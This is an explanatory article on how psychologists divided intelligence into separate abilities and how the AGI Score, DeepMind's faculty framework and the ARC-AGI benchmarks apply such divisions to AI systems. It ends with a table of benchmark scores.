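# Dividing general intelligence into separate abilities, and why benchmark scores may not track economically useful ability

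## How psychologists divided intelligence into separate abilities

Most psychologists who study human intelligence describe it as a set of partly separate abilities: reasoning about new problems, stored knowledge, several kinds of memory, perception and speed. People who do well in one tend to do well in the others, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether a single general ability explains this. Since 2025 researchers have also used lists of these abilities to score artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

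Most comparisons of AI systems use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though definitions differ. Suppose a system passes hard professional exams but cannot remember the instructions its user gave it yesterday. How intelligent is it, and how close is it to AGI? Separate scores for knowledge and memory would show the memory problem, which an exam score alone would not. Whether separate scores mean anything is an older question, which psychologists have studied mainly with data from people.

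### Spearman and the general factor

Psychologists began with evidence that intelligence was a single ability. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared how schoolchildren ranked on different kinds of performance. He used the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. At a preparatory school for boys, he had rankings in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and he tested how well the boys could tell apart two nearly identical tones. All fifteen correlations among these six measures were positive, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between music and telling tones apart. Later researchers found positive correlations between almost any pair of cognitive tests. Kyllonen, in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*,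 treats these correlations as the one fact that every theory of human abilities has to accommodate.

Spearman also corrected for errors of measurement, which pull correlations down. He divided the average correlation between two groups of measures by the square root of the product of the average correlations inside each group. At a village school, ratings of the children's intelligence correlated 0.38 on average with tests of hearing, sight and touch. The ratings correlated 0.55 with one another, and the sensory tests 0.25. Dividing 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25) gives about 1, and Spearman concluded that the factor common to the intelligence ratings was the same as the factor common to the sensory tests. In his model, each score has two parts, one due to this common factor, which psychologists now write as *g*, and one specific to the test.

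He found an exception himself. When he applied the same formula to two Latin exercises and two French exercises, he got 0.86, which means the Latin pair and the French pair shared only about 74% of what the exercises within each pair had in common. The other 26% was specific to Latin or to French. Very similar tasks therefore share something that *g* does not cover, and most of the later dispute is about how much weight to give it.

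Spearman's figures should be read with some caution. The chief pitch correlation came from only 22 boys, and his correction for error, which can inflate a noisy result, put the correlation between classics and general intelligence at 0.99. Modern estimates are lower. According to Kyllonen, the general factor accounts for 30 to 70% of the differences between people on a given test. The 1904 paper did not settle what *g* is, though according to Science News' *Essence of g*, Spearman came to think of it as a kind of "mental energy".

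### A worked example

Factor analysis, a statistical method that grew out of this work, explains the correlations among many test scores using a few unobserved variables, called factors. A test's loading on a factor is the strength of the link between them. If two tests shared only one factor, the correlation between them would equal the product of their loadings on it.

The example below uses invented correlations between four tests. Two are verbal (vocabulary and reading comprehension) and two are spatial (mentally rotating shapes and imagining folded paper).

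| | Vocabulary | Reading | Rotation | Folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Reading | 0.64 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Rotation | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Folding | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1 |

All the tests correlate positively with one another, so an analyst might try one general factor. Every test has a loading of 0.73 on the best single factor, which predicts a correlation of 0.53 (0.73 × 0.73) between any two tests. That is a fair summary, but the predicted correlation is too low for the two verbal tests and for the two spatial tests, and too high for every verbal-spatial pair.

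Another analyst drops *g* and uses a verbal factor and a spatial factor. Each test loads 0.80 on its own factor, and the two factors correlate 0.75 with each other. This predicts correlations of 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 within a pair and 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.48 across pairs, which fits the data exactly. But the model doesn't explain why people with high verbal ability also tend to have high spatial ability.

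The third option keeps both. A general factor accounts for what all four tests share, and each group factor accounts for what its own two tests share beyond that:

| | *g* | Verbal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Reading | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rotation | 0.69 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Folding | 0.69 | 0 | 0.40 |

Across pairs, only *g* contributes, and 0.69 × 0.69 gives 0.48. Within a pair the group factor adds 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, which brings the total to 0.64. Squaring the loadings divides up the variance of each test, meaning the spread of scores among the people who took it: 48% goes with *g*, 16% with the group factor, and 36% with the particular test and with error. (With only two groups, the analyst has to assume that verbal and spatial ability depend on *g* equally. Real test batteries have more groups, and the data can then fix those figures.)

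The models with and without *g* reproduce this table equally well, so the correlations alone cannot show whether *g* exists as a thing in the head.

### From Thurstone to Carroll

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone divided intelligence into several factors. In 1938 he reported results from a broader set of tests than Spearman's, given to a larger group made up entirely of college students. Many different sets of factors reproduce the same correlations equally well, much as one can draw the axes of a map at any angle without moving the towns. Thurstone chose the set in which each test loaded heavily on few factors and hardly at all on the rest. This gave him seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number facility, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. His sample probably made separate abilities easier to find, because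 students already selected for college differ less in general ability than the public does, which shrinks the correlations that *g* summarises.

Other researchers then showed that Spearman's and Thurstone's results were compatible. According to Kyllonen, they used the same type of model as in the last table, in which a score depends on a general factor, a group factor and something specific to the test.

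In the 1940s, Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence differently, into fluid ability, which a person uses on problems for which no learned procedure is available, and crystallised ability, the facts and skills a person has learned. His student John Horn later illustrated the difference with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear a shoe on it, and half of the others go barefoot. How many shoes are in use? Someone who has learned algebra can use crystallised ability to set up an equation and get the answer, 100. A child who hasn't learned algebra may get the same answer with fluid ability, by noticing that the one-legged patients wear one shoe each and that the two-legged patients average one each, because half of them wear two and half wear none.

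Horn kept adding abilities until his scheme had about 80 narrow ones and eight broad ones, including short-term memory, retrieval from long-term storage, processing speed, and visual and auditory processing. He rejected *g* altogether. He argued that the broad abilities change differently with age, and that the general factor an analyst extracts varies with the tests in the battery, which would be odd if it were a single real thing.

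In 1993 John Carroll published the largest attempt to settle the structure of intelligence, a reanalysis of more than 460 datasets collected over most of a century. He analysed all of them with a version of one procedure, essentially the arithmetic that turns the correlated verbal and spatial factors above into separate loadings on *g* and on the groups. He then decided which factors from different studies were the same ability, largely by his own informed judgement of their content. The result was a three-level hierarchy with eight broad abilities in the middle. These resembled Horn's broad abilities, but Carroll put *g* at the top and thought the evidence for it overwhelming.

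In the late 1990s Kevin McGrew, a specialist in intelligence testing, merged the two schemes into Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. The merger obscures the disagreement about *g*, and Carroll himself questioned the need for it. In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) now recommends speaking of a family of CHC theories instead of one. He also published an analysis of 46 tests that Carroll had left in his files, and added his own analysis with a general factor and group factors side by side. The results favoured Carroll's model over two prominent rivals. That supports Carroll's arrangement of the tests, but models of this kind tend to fit better partly because they have more loadings to adjust than simpler ones.

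### The three levels and the broad abilities

CHC theory arranges abilities in three levels. The bottom level has about 80 narrow abilities, each of which a psychologist can measure with a few similar tests. One is induction, the ability to find the rule behind a series of figures or letters. The middle level has broad abilities, which group narrow abilities that correlate closely. For example, fluid reasoning includes induction, step-by-step deduction and reasoning with quantities. In most versions, the top level is *g*. The number of broad abilities has grown over time, and the review *Giftedness* reports an update with 16. The ten below matter most for AI.

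| Broad ability | What it covers | Typical test for people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Solving problems for which no learned procedure is available | Choosing the figure that completes a pattern |
| Crystallised knowledge | Facts and skills already acquired through learning | Vocabulary, general information |
| Quantitative knowledge | Learned mathematics | Arithmetic and mathematical problems |
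| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing written language | Questions on a passage, spelling |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | Repeating a list of digits backwards |
| Long-term memory storage | Acquiring new information and keeping it after the task ends | Recalling a story after a delay |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Getting stored information back quickly and accurately | Naming as many animals as possible in a minute |
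| Visual processing | Perceiving images and transforming them in the mind | Mental rotation of shapes |
| Auditory processing | Distinguishing and interpreting sounds | Recognising distorted speech |
| Processing speed | Doing simple cognitive tasks quickly and correctly | Crossing out matching symbols against the clock |

Psychologists disagree about some of these divisions. Early versions of CHC theory had a single ability for long-term storage and retrieval, and critics objected that it mixed recalling facts with producing ideas, which is closer to creativity. Mathematical ability is also hard to classify. Carroll placed quantitative reasoning under fluid reasoning, while Horn treated quantitative knowledge as a separate broad ability.

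The border between fluid reasoning and *g* is the least clear. *Cognitive Ability Construct Definitions* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) describes *g* as the ability to learn and solve problems, and fluid ability as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior learning. Kyllonen considers the two identical or nearly so, and also finds a strong overlap among fluid reasoning, working memory and attention control. A test of fluid reasoning therefore tends to measure some of the other abilities in the table as well.

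### Evidence that the abilities are separable

Psychologists keep these abilities separate, despite their large overlap, partly because they change differently with age. Fluid reasoning peaks in the twenties, by most estimates, and then declines. Crystallised knowledge rises more slowly, holds steady through most of adulthood and begins to fall only after about 65. The two can correlate highly within one age group, but they can't be a single quantity if one rises while the other falls in the same person. The exact ages are less certain, because studies that compare young and old people on one date also compare people who went to school in different decades.

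Brain injury gives more dramatic evidence. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from Henry Molaison, a young man with severe epilepsy. William Scoville and Brenda Milner reported four years later that he scored 112 on the standard intelligence test of the time, slightly higher than his 104 before the operation. Yet he could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events, and he forgot conversations within minutes. He was much like an AI system that passes exams but cannot remember yesterday's instructions.

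Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described the reverse case around 1970. Their patient, known as K.F., could reliably repeat back only one or two spoken digits, but his ability to learn and keep new material was largely normal. Since each kind of memory can fail while the other survives, one cannot be just a weaker form of the other. Cases like these show that some of the brain's systems can fail separately, but they do not establish the exact ten divisions in the table. Crystallised knowledge, for instance, is everything a person has learned, and no single injury removes it.

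### Do broad scores add anything to *g*?

The strongest criticism within psychology is that separable abilities may still be hard to measure separately. In a 2019 journal issue devoted to critiques of CHC theory, Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom argued that scores for broad abilities mostly reflect *g* and add little to the overall score in predicting school achievement. Others in the same debate objected that the theory has too many abilities with too little replication, and that much of its support comes from a single commercial battery, the Woodcock-Johnson tests. The broad abilities do overlap substantially, with an average correlation of about 0.6 across 61 articles.

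In the worked example, a school psychologist adds a child's vocabulary and reading scores and labels the sum "verbal ability". About 59% of the variance in that sum comes from *g* and only about 20% from the verbal factor, with the rest due to the particular tests and to error. Subtracting the spatial sum from the verbal sum removes *g*, but 53% of the variance in the difference is test-specific variance and error. A child's profile may therefore show a verbal strength and a spatial weakness only because the child happened to do well on the vocabulary test that day.

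Defenders of broad abilities can partly answer the critics. The *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), which marked a hundred years since Spearman's paper, reports that specific abilities improve long-term forecasts of important life outcomes beyond what *g* alone can do, even though *g* sits at the top of the hierarchy. Also, when *g* and a broad ability overlap, their shared predictive power is credited to whichever one the analyst enters first. The critics enter *g* first, which is a defensible way to decide whether a school should pay for extra subtests but does little to show which ability is responsible for the outcome.

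*A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) gives a different reply, which does not start from *g*. It fits a network model, in which tests link directly to one another, to Woodcock-Johnson scores from people aged 9 to 19. Such models are consistent with theories in which *g* has no single cause. They offer another way to interpret the broad scores, but the data still come from the battery whose dominance the critics complained about. Wendy Johnson, who helped develop a rival model with verbal, perceptual and image-rotation factors, conceded that it had not found nature's true divisions either, because, as Kyllonen quotes her, "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it".

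On balance, the critics have the better case about the profiles of individual children, where the differences between scores are small and unreliable. Their case against separating abilities at all is weaker, since a doctor would have learned a great deal from Molaison's memory score that his IQ did not show.

### Factors describe differences between people

All of the factors in this history come from differences between people, so they are not a list of the parts of a mind. When *g* accounts for 48% of the variance in vocabulary scores, it explains 48% of the spread of scores in a group, not 48% of what one person does while defining a word. The same test can have a different loading in another group, as Thurstone's students illustrate.

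An ability that everyone has to the same degree produces no factor. If every person could hold exactly seven digits in mind, digit span would correlate with nothing, and factor analysts would have no reason to list it, even though people would still rely on it in every test. Long-term memory storage is close to this case. Healthy people vary in how well they remember, but almost all of them can keep an instruction from one day to the next, so the human data contain very little about what happens to other abilities when that capacity is missing. Researchers have had to study that in individual patients like Molaison.

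## Two frameworks that score AI systems ability by ability

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues in October 2025, turned the CHC list of abilities into a scoring scheme for AI systems. It defined AGI as an AI system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth of its abilities and how well it does in each area. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and his co-authors include Kevin McGrew, who put CHC theory together. Five months later, Google DeepMind published a framework with a different list of abilities and a different way of comparing machines with people.

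### How the AGI Score works

The 2025 scheme has ten abilities, which closely follow the CHC broad abilities. Each contributes at most 10 percentage points to the AGI Score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. Fluid reasoning is called "on-the-spot reasoning" and includes planning and theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes. Long-term memory retrieval includes avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that AI systems present as fact. The scheme leaves out movement and touch because its authors wanted to measure a mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors.

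Each ability splits into narrower ones with their own points. General knowledge, for example, gives 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. The science points depend on Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take at secondary school for university credit. A model gets 1 point if it can earn the top mark in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and 2 points if it can do so in two of them. The third subject adds nothing because the test is for an appreciable knowledge of science, not of every branch. In reading comprehension, a model can earn 1 point each for sentences, paragraphs and long documents.

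The scheme is a list of task descriptions with examples, not a fixed dataset. One task is to find the typos in a document of several pages. A person sets the task, judges the answers and awards the points. Published benchmarks serve as evidence, but Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat passing them as necessary but not sufficient. One reason is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or close copies. A grader can check for this by rewording a question and seeing whether the model still gets it right. Another reason is that fixed datasets tend to cover only part of the ability they are meant to measure. A human grader can switch to a better test when one appears.

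### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. They tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which automatically adjusts how long the model reasons before it replies.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
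| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, and the current version gives 57%.

The pattern is easier to see when the ten abilities are put into five groups. The grouping and the sums below do not come from the paper.

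| Group | Maximum | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics | 30 | 18 | 29 |
| Reasoning | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Memory (working memory, storage, retrieval) | 30 | 6 | 8 |
| Perception (visual and auditory) | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Speed | 10 | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5 got nearly full marks for what people learn at school and about a quarter of the marks for memory. Of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4, only two were for memory, and both came from tasks that involve images or a mixture of media. Those two points slightly understate its progress in memory, because the scheme tests working memory for text with short lists, which GPT-4 could already handle. The scheme counts GPT-5's improvement at handling long documents under reading.

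Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". The word became common in AI after the researcher Andrej Karpathy used "jagged intelligence" in 2024 to describe models that could solve hard mathematical problems yet fail at very simple ones, such as deciding whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was still using it for models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but make mistakes in elementary mathematics, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). A jagged profile has some abilities far above the human level and others far below it, but the AGI Score can show only the low ones, because the points stop at the level of a proficient adult. GPT-5 would get 10% for mathematics whether it was as good as a capable student or much better.

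OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5, but in August 2026 the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues graded both models themselves, but they invite anyone to apply the scheme, so a score for a newer model means little unless the reader knows who graded it and how.

### How far to trust the total

Grading by hand makes the result depend on the grader. Hendrycks and colleagues write that different people could arrive at their own estimates, and that readers can decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. A psychologist developing a test for people would have several graders mark the same answers separately, and would report how closely they agreed. The paper gives no such figure for GPT-4 or GPT-5. Differences between graders might fully explain a gap of two or three points between two models, but a gap of 30 points is too large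 to explain that way.

The points are also coarse. To earn the 2 points for common sense, a model has to score above 85% on PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical knowledge, and above 80% on a benchmark of ordinary moral judgement. There is no partial credit, so a model that scores 84% on PIQA gets neither point. For writing, a model earns all 3 points with an essay mark of 4 out of 6 on the exam for American graduate schools, as long as it has not memorised its answers. Writing far better essays would not raise its score.

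Because the abilities overlap, one weakness can lower a model's score on several of them. A model that handles only text loses all 20 points for visual and auditory processing and 8 of the 10 points for working memory, which go to remembering sounds, images and combinations of media. GPT-4 was graded as a text-only model, so it could have scored at most 72%. Part of GPT-5's improvement comes from being able to take in pictures and sound.

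Hendrycks and colleagues gave every ability 10% to reward breadth, and they say that other weightings could be reasonable. The effect of equal weights depends on how the list divides abilities. CHC theory counts learned knowledge, mathematics and literacy as three abilities, so together they get 30% of the total. Cattell's original crystallised ability covered all three, so a scheme that followed him would count them as one ability out of eight, worth 12.5%. The next table gives totals recalculated from the published scores, and its third row uses this weighting.

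| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities equally, as published | 27% | 57% |
| The five groups equally | 22% | 55% |
| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics as one ability out of eight | 19% | 47% |
| Perception and speed left out | 34% | 63% |

GPT-5 scores far above GPT-4 under every weighting, so the comparison between them is fairly safe. GPT-5's distance from 100% is uncertain, because its total moves by 16 points depending on the weighting, and the human data do not settle which weighting to use. This matters most to anyone who reads 57% as "a little over halfway to AGI". The remaining 43 points may also be much harder or much easier to gain than the first 57, and the scheme does not measure this.

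Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could score 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage, and so be badly impaired by amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total.

### Google DeepMind's framework

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier attempts, including the AGI Score, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their list of ten "cognitive faculties" draws on a wider range of evidence than CHC theory does, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. These methods can find abilities that factor analysis misses because people hardly differ in them.

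Eight of the faculties are basic:

- perception;
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking;
- executive functions, which include planning, holding back a wrong response and switching between ways of thinking.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite, because they need several basic faculties at once.

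Some of the divisions differ from those in CHC theory. DeepMind's list counts it as a failure of learning when a system can recall what it already knows but cannot update it, and as a failure of memory when a system takes in a new fact and later loses it. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed on every task rather than treating it as a faculty, but they point out that it depends partly on hardware and the network connection.

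They propose three steps. First, researchers test a system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning kept private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the ability.

Researchers then give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a large sample of people. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma.

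Last, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that does better than 620 of 1,000 people on the memory tasks is at the 62nd percentile for memory. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on even one faculty is likely to struggle in at least some real situations, while one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many.

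They describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, which is true for each faculty taken alone, but the half is made up of different people each time. If people's scores on the ten faculties follow a normal distribution and correlate 0.6 with one another, about the average for the broad abilities in CHC theory, only about 13% of people would be below the median on all ten. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would do at least as well as those people on all ten, and almost everyone else would beat it on at least one.

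Percentiles also hide how far a system falls short on abilities that hardly vary among people. Nearly every healthy adult can remember an instruction overnight, so a system that remembered most of it and a system that remembered none would both score near the bottom.

Burnell and colleagues want an estimate of uncertainty for every score, because tasks may be poor or may fail to isolate the faculty they are meant to test. An AI system can also give very different answers to the same question on different attempts. DeepMind has since built a separate benchmark to measure this inconsistency. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes its 544 prompts, which test whether a model answers simple everyday questions correctly every time.

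The 2026 paper does not score any real systems. Its three example profiles are hypothetical, and existing benchmarks are not good enough to produce real ones, according to the paper. Metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition have the least coverage, and many of the good benchmarks are public and therefore open to contamination.

### What the Kaggle contest produced

To fill some of these gaps, DeepMind held a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched the contest with the post *Measuring progress toward AGI* and invited the public to design tests for five faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000, and entries closed in April 2026.

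One grand prize went to GAUGE, a metacognition test. Its designers observed that a model may report that it is unsure and then answer anyway, so GAUGE measures both how well a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when its confidence is low. According to the winners' own press release, Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026), the designers tried GAUGE on eight models with questions from mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The release describes the method but does not give the models' scores.

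Another metacognition entry, *Prajna-Bench* (raman369ai, 2026), did report scores. It tested seven models on 100 items each, in three separate runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58 out of 1, and GPT-5.4 came second with 0.53. These are scores for 2026 models on one of DeepMind's faculties, but the entrant both designed and graded the test. They are also not percentiles, so they do not show how the models compare with people.

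*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* gives the fullest account of a winning entry. The blogger zxsimon and a partner shared a prize in the executive functions track for Turn Bench, a collection of simple turn-based games in which the situation changes partway through. In one set of games, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces them later. In one game, Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, had spent five days building a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this "a critical mistake", but concluded that it must finish the farm and kept building.

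The other set is a simplified battle game in which the player has to find out which creature beats which. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn, but then spent about ten turns rechecking the alternatives. By the time it committed, the rules had reversed.

Failures like these are informative because the games are easy. All five people who tried the battle games found them trivial. But five testers are not the large representative sample in DeepMind's protocol. zxsimon also points out that a model's score depends on how well the prompt brings out its ability, so no single prompt gives a clean measurement, and a low score may reflect poor prompting.

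The judging also drew complaints. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on the trade blog nocode.tech, reports that users of the forum Hacker News dismissed another grand-prize entry as obviously AI-generated. This is second-hand evidence about one entry, and it does not show that the other tests are bad. Still, DeepMind itself requires independent verification, so someone other than the designers and the prize judges would have to check the tests.

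The contest covered only five of the ten faculties, and the entrants used their own scales, so their results cannot simply be combined into a cognitive profile.

### Where the frameworks differ

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the list | CHC theory, which rests mainly on factor analysis | Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science |
| Human comparison | A "well-educated adult", with no human sample | A large sample of adults with at least upper secondary education |
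| Result | A profile and a total out of 100% | A profile of percentiles with no total |
| Tools | Off for some tasks and on for others | On, if they are built into the system |
| Systems scored | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | None |

The human comparison is the clearest advantage of DeepMind's design. Hendrycks and colleagues give no human score to compare with GPT-5's 57%. Their "well-educated adult", who would score 100%, is a highly proficient person who has mastered every area they test, not just someone with a degree. Many graduates would presumably fall short, particularly in calculus or in telling rhythms apart. Without giving people the tasks, nobody can say how many would, or whether an ordinary adult would score 70% or 95%.

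The disagreement about tools is harder to settle. For example, a grader may want to test how well a system remembers historical events when the system can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues consider search a workaround that can mask an unreliable memory, and they turn it off when they test common sense, though they allow it for questions about current affairs. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools. They argue that developers often do not disclose how their systems work, that the parts may be impossible to separate, and that people use the model with its tools.

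They admit that the test no longer measures memory when search is turned on, and that the same model can seem more intelligent after someone improves its harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. Their partial remedy is to give the people in the comparison sample the same tools.

Developers can find a model's weak parts more easily by testing it without tools, but tests of the whole system are more useful to someone deciding whether to use it. A score in either framework therefore needs a note of which tools were enabled. DeepMind's framework is better designed for comparing machines with people, but nobody has yet collected the human data and run the tests, so only the AGI Score has measurements.

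### Neither framework predicts automation

Hendrycks and colleagues state that their AGI Score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. They distinguish human-level ability from economic value, since a technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A system could reach an AGI Score of 100% without meeting that description.

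Burnell and colleagues expect the faculties they list to matter in practice. A system that cannot plan, for instance, would probably struggle with long, multi-step tasks. But they say researchers still have to demonstrate such links, and anyone who deploys a system must test it on the actual work from beginning to end. If it fails, cognitive tests could help explain why.

zxsimon is more doubtful, even about the prize-winning Turn Bench. Psychologists have decades of evidence connecting test scores with success at work, and hardly any such evidence exists for language models. The less a test resembles the job, the weaker the reason to expect that a model with a high score will do the job well.

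## Reasoning on new problems and stored knowledge

On the AGI Score, GPT-4 got 8 of the 10 points for general knowledge and none for reasoning on new problems, while GPT-5 got 9 and 7. Scoring these abilities separately requires telling them apart, but a correct answer doesn't show whether the model recalled it or reasoned it out.

Suppose three students get full marks on the exam question "What do the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to?" Anna has seen the question before and remembers the answer, 5,050. Ben has learned the formula n(n + 1)/2 and puts in 100. Carla knows neither, but she notices that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and 3 + 98 all make 101, and that there are 50 such pairs.

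The examiner can tell them apart by changing the question. If the numbers run from 1 to 137, Anna is stuck, while Ben's formula still gives the right answer, 9,453. If the examiner asks instead for the sum of the digits in the numbers from 0 to 99, Ben's formula no longer fits. Carla can use her idea again, because the digits of 0 and 99 add to 18, as do the digits of 1 and 98, and 50 such pairs make 900.

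This works less well with a language model, which trains on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. The digit question is an old exercise with a standard solution, so a change that is new to Ben may be routine for the model. People outside the company that built the model usually can't check whether its training text included the changed question. A failure on that question is therefore more informative than a success. A model that gets 5,050 right and 9,453 wrong probably recalled the first answer, but one that gets 900 right may have reasoned or used a method from its training text.

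### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, however hard the task is. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, probably using an ability that also helps them learn other things. A chess program may have got its skill from its programmers or from millions of practice games. Chollet wrote that developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had.

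His formula, simplified, is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Skill is how well the system performs after learning. Value is how heavily the task is weighted, based on how much it matters to whoever is measuring. Priors are the share of the solution that the system had before it started to learn the task, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Chollet measures both by the length of computer programs. A system has strong priors for a task if a short program can turn what it already contains into a solution.

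Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution has to go beyond what worked in training. Chollet gives the example of labelled points on a line. The point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true", so the simplest rule is that positive numbers are "true". The next point, at −0.1, is also "true", so the rule fails. A learner that kept both earlier points and copied the label of the nearer one would be right. A task on which the simplest rule from training always works has a generalisation difficulty of zero and adds nothing to the score.

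In this invented example, three systems reach the same skill on a task with a value of 1:

| | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| Slow learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| System built for the task | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |

An exam would rank all three systems equally. The formula gives the last one a low score because it had nearly the whole solution from the start, which left it little to generalise. Prior practice on similar puzzles lowers a model's score, but knowledge unrelated to the task, such as poetry it has read, hardly counts against it.

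Nobody can calculate this score for a real model. There is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job, and the formula also requires an exact account of what the model contained before it saw the task. Chollet wanted a definition that would lead to better tests and did not claim it was the only correct one. He published a test along with it.

### The three versions of ARC-AGI

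Each puzzle in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, has a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other. One such rule might be to colour in every enclosed shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and some basic geometry, which is meant to give people and machines the same prior knowledge. Each puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles for official scoring are private, so a model cannot simply remember the answers.

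ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules. The solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds on the earlier test.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the benchmark. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning, so it has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what the goal probably is and plan a way to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

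The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with a typical successful human player. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. The ratio of human actions to model actions is squared, so a model that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for that level. Later levels carry more weight. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human player.

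The next table shows how scores changed on each version. The figures come from *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores.

| | An early result | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% (2020 contest winner) | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (2025 contest winner) | 90.4% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (best model at release, March 2026) | 30.2% | 100.0% |

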